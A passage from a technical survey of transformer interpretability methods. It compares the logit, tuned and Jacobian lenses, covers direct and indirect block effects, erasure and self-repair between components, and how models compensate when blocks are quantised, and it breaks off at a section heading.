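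In one exception, the prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to the last word. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few blocks, despite the obvious repetition. At the position of the first "plasma", however, the word ranked unusually high throughout. Attention probably copied it from there to the final position late, and the readout at one position can't show information that attention hasn't yet copied from another.

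The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work. A model could rotate the residual stream at every block and still compute the same function, but its intermediate readouts would then be gibberish. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this: blocks add to the stream, which makes keeping the same basis easy, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

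This method works less well on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token itself. They also measured bias by averaging the readouts over many positions and comparing this with the average final output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the divergence between the average final outputs of two Pythia models of very different sizes was 0.0068 bits. An intermediate readout with that much bias is hard to interpret as the model's provisional prediction.

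### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to train a correction for each depth. The tuned lens first passes the stream through an affine map, meaning a matrix $A_k$ and a constant vector $b_k$, and then through the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

$$q_k = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Norm}(A_k h^{(k)} + b_k)\cdot W_U\big), \qquad \min_{A_k,\,b_k}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_k)\right].$$

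Here $p$ is the model's final output. The model stays frozen, and each map starts as the identity, so training begins from the logit lens. The constant vector makes up for what later blocks add on average, and the matrix corrects for changes of basis. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

The trained readouts had lower perplexity than the logit lens in all the models tested, and much less bias. Belrose and colleagues also looked for the directions in the stream with the most influence on the tuned lens, and found that removing them tended to affect the model's own output disproportionately too.

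The lens is trained to match the model's output rather than the true next token. Using information about the next token that the model doesn't use therefore doesn't reduce the loss, but approximating the usual effect of later blocks does.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a third readout at Anthropic. The Jacobian lens also uses one matrix per depth, but obtains it from the model's gradients instead of by training it to match the output. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. This one holds the effect of a small change in each entry of the stream after block $k$ on each entry of the final stream:

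$$J_k = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(k)}_{t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h^{(k)}) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Norm}(J_k h^{(k)})\cdot W_U\big).$$

To compute the matrices $J_k$, one runs the model on a passage and stores the residual stream at every depth and position. Propagating the gradient of a single entry of the final vector back through the blocks fills one row of every $J_k$, and repeating this for each entry completes the matrices. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the matrices over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. By default, they stopped the calculation just before the last block because including that block sometimes added noise.

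The average also covers later positions $t'$, so the lens gives the words that a vector tends to make the model produce at the current position or later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with the logit and tuned lenses, which mainly estimate the next token. Like them, the Jacobian lens outputs single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that "blackmail", which takes several tokens, appeared only as "black" and "ext".

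Setting $J_k$ to the identity gives back the logit lens, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. The true Jacobian depends on the prompt, which is a weakness of using an average. To address this, the paper sorts the vectors at each depth into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the results with learned weights. A lens may also not carry over between versions of a model. *Silent Dissent* (2026) refitted the Jacobian lens on the instruction-tuned Gemma because the available one came from the base model.

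All three lenses replace the remaining blocks with something simpler. The logit lens replaces them with nothing, the Jacobian lens with their average linear response, and the tuned lens with the best affine shortcut to the output. The toy model without normalisation, in which the score is $b$ and block 2 adds 1.5 times $a$ to it, shows the difference. If the tuned lens trains on prompts with different embeddings, the readouts are:

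| | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| After block 1, (3, 0) | 0 | 4.5 | 4 |
| After block 2, (3, 4.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| After block 3, (3, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The Jacobian lens includes what block 2 will do with $a$, but leaves out the constants that blocks 1 and 3 add. The tuned lens has learned the constants as well, so it gives the final score before any block has run.

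### Answers that appear too late or too early

An untrained readout can miss an answer that is present in another basis. Training the readout can correct for the change of basis, but the readout can then predict an answer that the model has not yet computed. Any such correction also assumes something about what the later blocks will do, so no intermediate choice of readout is neutral.

Gurnee and colleagues show both errors on a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers in two steps. The unspoken middle step is Mars, and the answer is "red". With the Jacobian lens, the top readout is "color" at first, then "Mars" and then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and then "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it gives only meaningless fragments. The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% onward, with "Mars" ranked lower at some depths. Over six sets of prompts with a known middle step, the Jacobian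 lens recovered that step most reliably and the tuned lens least reliably. The Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets.

Examining the tuned lens's components showed that its matrix was nearly the identity in the first third of the model. Its advantage over the logit lens there came almost entirely from its constant vector, which is the same for every input. At those depths, the tuned lens was therefore predicting tokens that are likely in general, regardless of the text.

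Multiplication in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 blocks, gives a more direct comparison, because activation patching shows when the answer begins to affect the output. A researcher at Anthropic averaged the residual stream over many problems with the same answer, such as 168, which removes most of what is specific to the factors, and then copied this average into a run on a different problem. Copying it in at layer 20 very rarely made the model answer 168. The effect rose from layer 22 and was complete by layer 24. The logit lens readout had barely begun to change at that point, so it lagged the patching result by several layers.

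A trained linear probe on the same model had the opposite problem. At layer 20, where patching still had very little effect, the probe's top three predictions included the model's eventual output digit 90% of the time. Its confidence was about the same at layer 5. The model has almost certainly not done the multiplication by then, but the factors are already in the stream, and a probe can compute part of the answer from them.

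Patching helps with the dilemma because it uses the model's own later blocks as the readout. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar check after Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen a sport and the Jacobian lens gave "Soccer". They swapped the lens's directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the stream, and the model answered "Rugby". On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the middle step changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. These results are good evidence that the model uses the Jacobian lens's directions, but weaker evidence that the lens is the best readout, because the method constructs those directions from effects on the output.

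### How well the Jacobian lens holds up elsewhere

An independent test on GPT-2 did not reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens. The test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token at each depth. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 depths tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, its median rank for the token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 passages instead of 30 made almost no difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage reduced its average median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, still far worse than the logit lens's.

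Most of this is expected from Gurnee and colleagues' own results. They found the Jacobian lens to be the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, worse even than the logit lens through most of the model, and they consider this a feature. The logit lens also works best on GPT-2. But the Jacobian lens also did worse on the tokens one to five places further on, by 8 to 9 nats in GPT-2 Small. This result is harder to dismiss because later tokens are part of what the lens averages over. The test did not measure how well the lens recovers intermediate steps, which it did well on Claude.

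The GPT-2 test also showed that a good rank at an early depth can largely reflect token frequency. Both lenses share a constant term that favours common tokens. Subtracting it worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first depth from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992.

In a comparison on DeepSeek V3, a far larger model, the methods performed about equally well. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked the model for the sum of two atomic numbers and put ten meaningless dots between the question and the answer. They then looked for the two numbers and their sum in the residual stream, and counted how often the correct value ranked first among whole numbers. The table gives the result at the best layer and position for each value, on the 244 questions that the model answered correctly.

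| | Best layer | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 50 | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Second number | 51 | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| Sum | 59 | 88.5% | 88.1% |

The best layer and position were the same for both lenses in every row. Brauer and colleagues concluded that the Jacobian lens finds the values no earlier and no more reliably than the other lens. But these layers are all in the last fifth of the model, where Gurnee and colleagues also found that the two lenses converge, so the table doesn't show how they compare in earlier layers. Brauer and colleagues didn't use a tuned lens because it favours the eventual output over the middle steps they were looking for.

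Elsewhere the choice of lens does change the apparent depth. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on a score called loudness. In GPT-OSS-20B, the logit lens score peaks at layer 13 and declines earlier than the Jacobian lens score. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the logit lens profile is flat from layer 0 to 33, so its highest point, at layer 2, doesn't indicate depth. Token by token, the two lenses' scores correlated at only 0.32 to 0.60.

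### Stages of depth

Running readouts also underlie attempts to describe what blocks at different depths generally do. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed four stages, based on models with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins pieces of words and names into units | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens; deleting the first block ruins the output |
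| Feature engineering | Builds up meanings and facts | Probes for word sense do best mid-model, while the logit lens is still undecided |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | From about the midpoint, the logit lens narrows down and "prediction neurons" become common |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | "Suppression neurons" take over in the last blocks, and MLP outputs grow |

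A prediction neuron is an MLP neuron that strongly raises the logits of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron is one that strongly lowers them. Lad and colleagues also deleted single blocks and swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. Most of the damage came from changing blocks at the two ends of the model, and swapping blocks did less damage than deleting them.

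The boundary between the second and third stages depends on a lens, though the deletion results do not. Lad and colleagues identified prediction neurons by multiplying their output weights by the unembedding, which assumes the same shared basis as the logit lens. If the middle blocks write candidate answers in another basis, both the neuron measure and the logit lens will place the start of prediction too late. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate and the stages as average trends that individual tokens may not follow.

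Later work supports the first stage. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used causal interventions and found that models join word pieces mainly in their early layers, in every architecture tested. A linear probe at that depth could also predict whether the joining would succeed.

Where prediction begins is more disputed. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) use the tuned lens to argue that models guess from the first layer and then refine the guess. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of those early guesses had changed by the end. But a tuned lens whose output did not depend on its input would also give common tokens, as Gurnee and colleagues found at early depths in Claude. This cannot fully explain the Pythia result,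 because a constant readout would give the same token every time. Gupta and colleagues also checked the lens and concluded that the early guesses do reflect information in the early layers, but calling them the model's guesses still seems too strong.

Gupta and colleagues' account of multiple-choice questions has better support. In the tuned lens readouts, the valid options (A to D, say) rise to the top ranks in the first half of the model, and the model chooses among them in the remaining layers. To test this, they copied the vector at the answer position from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. When they copied it in early layers, Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter, but when they copied it in later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". The switch came at about the depth indicated by the tuned lens. The experiment shows when the answer position becomes tied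 to one set of options, but the evidence that the model chooses among them afterwards comes only from the lens readouts.

Gurnee and colleagues divide Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three bands. Up to about 38% of the depth, the Jacobian lens gives almost nothing meaningful. From there to about 92%, it gives concepts, such as "Mars", that are neither in the input nor about to be output. The next token dominates only in the last few blocks. This does not fit easily with the view that the middle blocks mostly refine guesses about the next word. Part of the disagreement must come from the lenses themselves, since the tuned lens is trained on next-token predictions and the Jacobian lens also averages over later positions.

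The first boundary also appears without a lens. Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and followed the resulting vector through the model. In early layers, the vector changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed.

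## How blocks act through, erase and compensate for one another

A block can be essential to a prediction without contributing to it directly. In the toy model without normalisation, where the score is $b$, block 1 contributes 0 directly, but removing it lowers the final score from 4.0 to 1.0 because block 2 then writes less. This fall of 3.0 is block 1's total effect.

In the definitions of McGrath and colleagues, one isolates a direct effect by replacing the block's output while holding all later blocks at what they wrote in the original run. For an indirect effect, the block keeps its original output, and the later blocks write what they would have written after the replacement. As long as the denominator of the final normalisation stays fixed, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. The toy model gives these values, each being the fall in the score when one removes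 the block:

| | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Block 2 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Block 3 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

The direct effects add up to the score of 4.0, but the total effects add up to 7.0 because 3 points of block 2's output also depend on block 1. Removing either block loses those points, so they are counted twice, and total effects therefore can't be read as shares of a score.

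Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, splits the logits into what a component writes and what all later components write, and calls the second part the indirect effect. This can overstate the indirect effect, because later components may write to the logits even without the earlier one. In the toy model, the blocks after block 1 write 4.0, but they would have written 1.0 without block 1, so only 3.0 is an effect of block 1.

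McGrath and colleagues measured direct and total effects in their 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention part or MLP at the last position with its output on a different prompt, and averaged over 15 such replacements. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, like block 1 in the toy model. But for most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This was surprising because removing a layer loses its own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it, so one would expect the total effect to be at least as large. Either later layers were already cancelling part of the contribution, or they compensated for it once it was removed.

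### Writing that a later block removes

The residual stream has limited room, and Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components free up space by clearing out what earlier ones wrote. Janiak et al. found a clear case in 2023 in GELU-4L, a small model with four blocks. They followed the output $\mathbf{b}$ of one attention head in the first block and measured how much of it remained in the stream $\mathbf{a}$ at each later point:

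$$\text{PR}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{b}\|^2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means it is gone. The ratio stayed near 1 through the second block and fell to 0.12 after the attention part of the third. Six of that block's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 90% of the first head's output. To check that these heads were reacting to the first head, Janiak et al. subtracted its output from the input that determines what the six heads copy. The ratio then stayed at 0.91.

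Direct logit attribution counts what the first head writes and what the six later heads remove as separate, opposing contributions. Across the model's top two predictions on ordinary text, the two sets of contributions had a correlation of −0.70. Janiak et al. then wrote four prompts whose correct answers aligned with the first head's output. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The head's attributed contribution is higher for "bottom" than for "top". But this contribution stayed about the same when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, so its apparent support for "bottom" doesn't depend on what the prompt says. The same replacement greatly changed the contributions of the other leading heads.

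That example involves one head in one very small model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested for erasure between whole blocks in much larger models by comparing the directions in which different blocks write, on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring blocks tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. Blocks further apart did not oppose each other on average. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no such pattern, which matters because so much of the field's work has been done on GPT-2.

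Patrawala and colleagues approximated the next block by a linear function near its actual input to find out what it removes. If the previous block writes one unit in some direction, the next block adds $\lambda$ units in the same direction, leaving $1+\lambda$. For the fifty strongest directions in the previous block's output, which together account for at least 15% of its variance, $\lambda$ clustered around −1, which removes the previous block's contribution completely, and around 0.5, which strengthens it. They suggest that a block writes several candidate meanings and the next block removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this explanation.

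The finding means that a single block's output is a poor guide to what stays in the stream. It gives less reason to doubt measurements of a block's direct contribution to an answer, because the cosines cover all directions, not just the one that separates "Rome" from "Paris". The opposition was also strongest in the first two-thirds of the models' layers, while the largest direct contributions usually come later.

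### Changing confidence through the normalisation

The confidence neurons that Baroni and colleagues removed from GPT-2 Medium change the model's certainty but contribute little to any logit difference. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) call them entropy neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* and explain why they don't favour any token. GPT-2 Small's unembedding converts the 768 numbers in the residual stream into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any logit. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions.

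Adding a third coordinate, $c$, which the score ignores, reproduces this in the toy model with normalisation. The final vector (3, 4) has length 5 and a score of 4/5, or 0.80. If a neuron writes 12 into $c$, the length becomes 13 and the score falls to 4/13, or 0.31. The neuron's direct contribution is zero, and the score still favours the same token, but less strongly.

Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, first letting the denominator of the final normalisation vary and then holding it fixed. The two results differed substantially for six entropy neurons but not significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For some of the entropy neurons, fixing the denominator removed most of the effect on loss. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

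Stolfo and colleagues use "direct effect" for the effect with a fixed normalisation denominator, whereas Baroni and colleagues include the rescaling, so the same neuron has a small direct effect in one paper and a large one in the other. When Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation from the model, these neurons kept their large weights but could no longer affect confidence in this way, so you can't tell whether a neuron does anything from its weights alone.

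### Values that are readable but unused

A running readout or a trained probe shows that a value is present in the stream. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested whether a model uses such a value, on a task where the plausible intermediate steps are known exactly. The model receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, and must give the digit at that position when one writes $N$ in base $B$:

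$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the quotient is 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and the answer is 15. Three ten-block transformers trained from scratch on the task answered an average of 99.83% of held-out questions correctly.

The formula suggests that the model computes the quotient $N/B^D$ and then uses it to work out the digit. Probes seemed to confirm this. At the position of the token for $D$, a linear probe recovered the quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.50 for a linear formula using only the three input numbers.

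The answer positions can get information from the token for $D$ only through attention. Darade and Thorat therefore replaced what these positions received from that token with what they would have received in a second prompt, the donor. If the quotient travels along this route, changing $N$ or $B$ in the donor should also change the answer.

| The donor prompt has a different | Gives the original answer | Gives the donor's answer |
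|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The route carries only $D$. Probes can read the quotient at that token, but the answer positions don't take it from there. Probes could also recover it fairly well before any training, so much of its readability comes from how an untrained network mixes its inputs. Darade and Thorat do not claim that the model never computes the quotient, since it might do so at the answer positions, which they did not analyse. A misleading probe would be much harder to detect in ordinary language, where nobody can write down the right intermediate steps.

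### Why damage can seem too small

The output may hardly change when one damages a component, even if that component was doing real work. McGrath and colleagues give two simple circuits in which this happens. In both, an early block writes 3 towards the answer, and removing that block leaves the output the same:

| | Early block writes | Later block writes | Output | Later block writes if the early block is gone | Output |
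|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The early block has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 0 in both rows. In the first row, its contribution never reached the output. In the second, it produced the whole answer, but another block compensated when it was removed.

The first known example of such a takeover came from GPT-2 Small. When the model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads copy the right name, "Mary", to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

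McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour at the level of whole attention layers and named it the Hydra effect. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which usually lower the logit of the model's top choice, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, the random switching off of parts of a model during training, which had earlier been suggested as a possible cause.

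Some compensation happens without backup components. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logit of a word when earlier components predict it and it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again, and the head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. If the component that predicted "love" is removed, the head stops lowering that logit, which offsets part of the removal's effect. In the task with the two names, suppression heads of this kind accounted for 39% of the compensation.

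Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a numerical example of such a case. If one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds with $-0.7x$, removing the first lowers the logit by only $0.3x$. They tested individual heads on ordinary text, up to a million tokens per model, and found compensation in every model family they tried. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that they doubted a simple rule could describe it. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after they removed a head that had been raising it. They roughly estimated that the final normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect by rescaling the final vector, which is shorter after the head is removed.

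### Backups or counterweights

Compensating components might switch on only after a failure, or they might respond in proportion to any disturbance. The difference matters for quantisation because rounding usually disturbs a component far less than removing it does. Components that switch on only after a failure might therefore not react to rounding at all.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for the proportional response. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of just removing this signal, they changed it in steps. They write its strength as $\lambda$, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. At each step they measured how much 81 later components supported the verdict. For 68 of them, the support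 $E$ fitted a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Most of the 68 had a negative slope $\gamma$, and Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. With made-up values of 0.5 for the constant and −1 for $\gamma$, a counterweight contributes −0.5 in the intact model and +0.5 when the signal is gone. The component follows the same rule in both conditions, but someone who tested only those two would think a backup had taken over.

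The evidence from Ahmad and colleagues does not establish their view that this explains self-repair in general. They studied one task, with the answer in a single token, and chose components whose output weights relate to words for truth or falsehood. On the two-name task in GPT-2 Small, only seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line. Patrawala and colleagues provide some independent support. When they scaled a block's output up or down, the next block's opposition changed almost linearly. If compensation generally works like this, it affects measurements that introduce small rounding errors as well as those that remove whole components.

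### Accounting for the missing damage

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured compensation for rounding directly. (They are a different group from the Gupta and colleagues who studied how models use their depth.) They used the two-name task and damaged retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit. They then compared how much the damaged heads lost with how far the logit difference between the names fell at the output:

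$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

The deficit $D$ is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lost, and $H$ is the harm, the fall at the output. The other three terms make up the gap between them:

- $R$, the release, is the amount by which copy-suppression heads reduce their opposition to the right name.
- $B$, the backup response, is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLPs, including any retrieval heads left undamaged.
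- $N$ is the remaining change, which comes from the final normalisation.

The identity comes from splitting the logit difference into direct contributions before and after the damage, using the same denominator both times, and subtracting. It always holds apart from tiny numerical errors, so only the sizes of the terms are informative. A positive $R$, $B$ or $N$ offsets damage, and a negative one adds to it.

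In GPT-2 XL, copy-suppression heads normally lower the logit difference by 0.41, about 9% of its value. When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten retrieval heads with the largest direct contributions, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Release of this suppression supplied 0.32 and the backup response 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for the normalisation. With 20 or more heads removed, the backup response was at least twice the release, because little suppression was left to release. With the largest numbers of heads removed, the model still preferred the right name on average, even though the lost contributions exceeded the original logit difference and would have made it prefer the wrong name without compensation.

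They then rounded retrieval heads in Pythia-410M instead of removing them. They stored the attention weights of ten heads with 4 bits and left everything else at full precision. The ten heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the output fell by only 0.54 because the rest of the model made up 1.16, about two-thirds of the loss. They deliberately used a poor calibration, stretching the range of permitted values on one side to three times what the weights needed, which left fewer values for the weights themselves. The result is good evidence that models compensate for rounding as well as removal, but it doesn't show how much damage a well-designed quantiser would do or how much of that damage the model would compensate for.

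### Compensation in small and large models

Removing ten heads damages some models more than others, so Gupta and colleagues compared models at the same deficit of 0.5 logits, interpolating between the numbers of heads they had tested. Some of the entries below are approximate because they were calculated by subtraction from their percentages.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit, $D$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
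| Release, $R$ | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Backup and normalisation, $B + N$ | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Harm at the output, $H$ | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The heads made the same direct contribution in both models. After they were removed, the small model favoured the correct name slightly more than before, while in the large model about three-quarters of the loss reached the output. Someone who judged the heads only by the effect of removing them would conclude that they don't matter in the small model.

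A second experiment used 2,000 new prompts and a deficit of about 0.8 logits. Gupta and colleagues also repeated the test while holding the main backup heads and the copy-suppression heads at their original outputs, so that these heads could not respond to the damage.

| Pythia model | $D$ | $R$ | $B$ | $N$ | $H$ | $H$ with responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
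| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

(At 1.4B, blocking the responses also reduced the deficit itself, to 0.71.)

Compensation is complete up to 1.4 billion parameters and clearly incomplete from 2.8 billion. Gupta and colleagues attribute the change to both release and backup, but in these figures release is large only in the smallest model, and backup accounts for nearly all the compensation at 1B and 1.4B. The large models still have protective responses, since blocking them makes the harm much worse. In the 12B model, holding just the backup heads at their original outputs added about 0.30 logits of harm, although the net response of all the other attention heads was only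 0.07. Positive and negative responses may cancel in the total, which Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested.

The comparison also worked with 4-bit rounding and a properly fitted range of values. In Pythia, the share of the deficit that reached the output was 0.55 at 410M parameters and 0.91 at 12B, with some variation in between. In Meta's OPT models, it rose from 0.41 at 125M to 0.98 at 6.7B. Two Pythia models never lost as much as half a logit of direct contribution, even when Gupta and colleagues rounded many more heads.

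These shares are higher than those for removing heads. In Pythia-410M, the model fully compensated for a loss of half a logit from removal, but more than half of a roughly similar loss from rounding reached the output. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, suggests a possible reason. It compares removing a block with disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed, and finds that compensation depends on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance. A rounding error is probably somewhere between a removal and an unrelated disturbance, so compensation for a removed block may be a poor estimate of compensation for a rounded one.

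All the language-model results in this comparison come from one retrieval task with 30 sentence templates, and from heads that Gupta and colleagues selected because they retrieve names. The team also rounded individual heads, whereas a per-block test rounds whole blocks, including any suppression heads and MLPs in them. Other blocks could therefore hide quite a different share of the damage in a per-block test.

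### Readouts that rise too high

Gupta and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the undamaged models. In the four smaller Pythia models, the average logit difference between the right and wrong names rose above its final value partway through the model and then fell, which they call an overshoot. In the 6.9B and 12B models, the difference was largest at the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that copy suppression corrects the overshoot in small models. This would explain why suppression lowers the logit difference by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, and so why the small model has more suppression to release.

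In versions of the models saved earlier in training, the overshoot and the suppression broadly developed together, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show that one caused the other. The overshoot also depends on the choice of score. When Gupta and colleagues compared the right name with the average of all other tokens rather than with the wrong name, the average score peaked at the last layer in all six models. Some of the fall after the peak also comes from recomputing the normalisation at every depth. An overshoot is therefore a reason to look for suppression, but its size doesn't measure how much suppression there is.

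### Reading either number as importance

Direct contributions show which blocks produced the score on a particular run, but they are a poor measure of how much the model needs each block. An early block can have a direct contribution of zero and still be indispensable, and other blocks may erase or replace most of what a block with a large contribution adds.

Per-block quantisation sensitivity avoids some of these problems because it measures a total effect, including what a block passes on to later blocks. KL divergence also reflects changes in confidence. High sensitivity shows that the output depends on the block's exact weights, but low sensitivity is ambiguous because rounding may have barely changed the block's output, the change may not have mattered to the prediction, or other blocks may have compensated for it. Comparing the block's output before and after rounding tests the first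 possibility, and holding later components at their original outputs, as Gupta and colleagues did, tests the third.

Backups are especially hard to find by testing one component at a time. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can be exactly the same for an idle backup and an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each head's effect with and without the main heads present, and rank heads by how much the effect increases when the main heads are removed. In GPT-2 Small, this ranked a backup head above an ordinary one 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. However, the method requires knowing beforehand which main heads to remove.

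Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect is irrelevant or important if the rest of the model fully compensates for its loss. It is important to someone explaining how the model produced an answer, because it contributed directly to that answer, but it may not be to someone deciding where to save bits, provided that the compensating components stay intact. Rushing and Nanda are not very worried that compensation will hide the main components of a circuit, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial compensation. Compensation is more likely to mislead in borderline cases.

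Compensation depends on the other components being intact, which is a serious concern for compression. When Gupta and colleagues removed half of a model's heads at random, compensation averaged around zero, probably because many of the heads that would have compensated were also gone. A block that seems safe to round while every other block is at full precision may be less safe once the others are rounded too.

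## Quantising one block at a time

Measuring a block's quantisation sensitivity requires no gradients and no theory of what the block does. Wickramasinghe, Muthuvelan and colleagues (2026), in *QuBLAST*, write the procedure as a loop:

1. Run the full-precision model on a fixed text and record its loss. For KL divergence, also store its output probabilities.
2. Round the weights of one block to the chosen number of bits and leave every other block alone.
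3. Run the model on the same text and record how much the loss, the output probabilities or the task accuracy changed.
4. Put the block's original weights back.
5. Repeat for every block and every bit width.

The results for one bit width, listed from the first block to the last, form a sensitivity map. Testing a 32-block model at five bit widths takes 160 runs. *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity* (2026) rounds single attention matrices instead. Wickramasinghe and colleagues round whole blocks because Qwen3-8B has more than 250 matrices. They keep the embedding and the unembedding at full precision throughout.

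### Restoring a block instead

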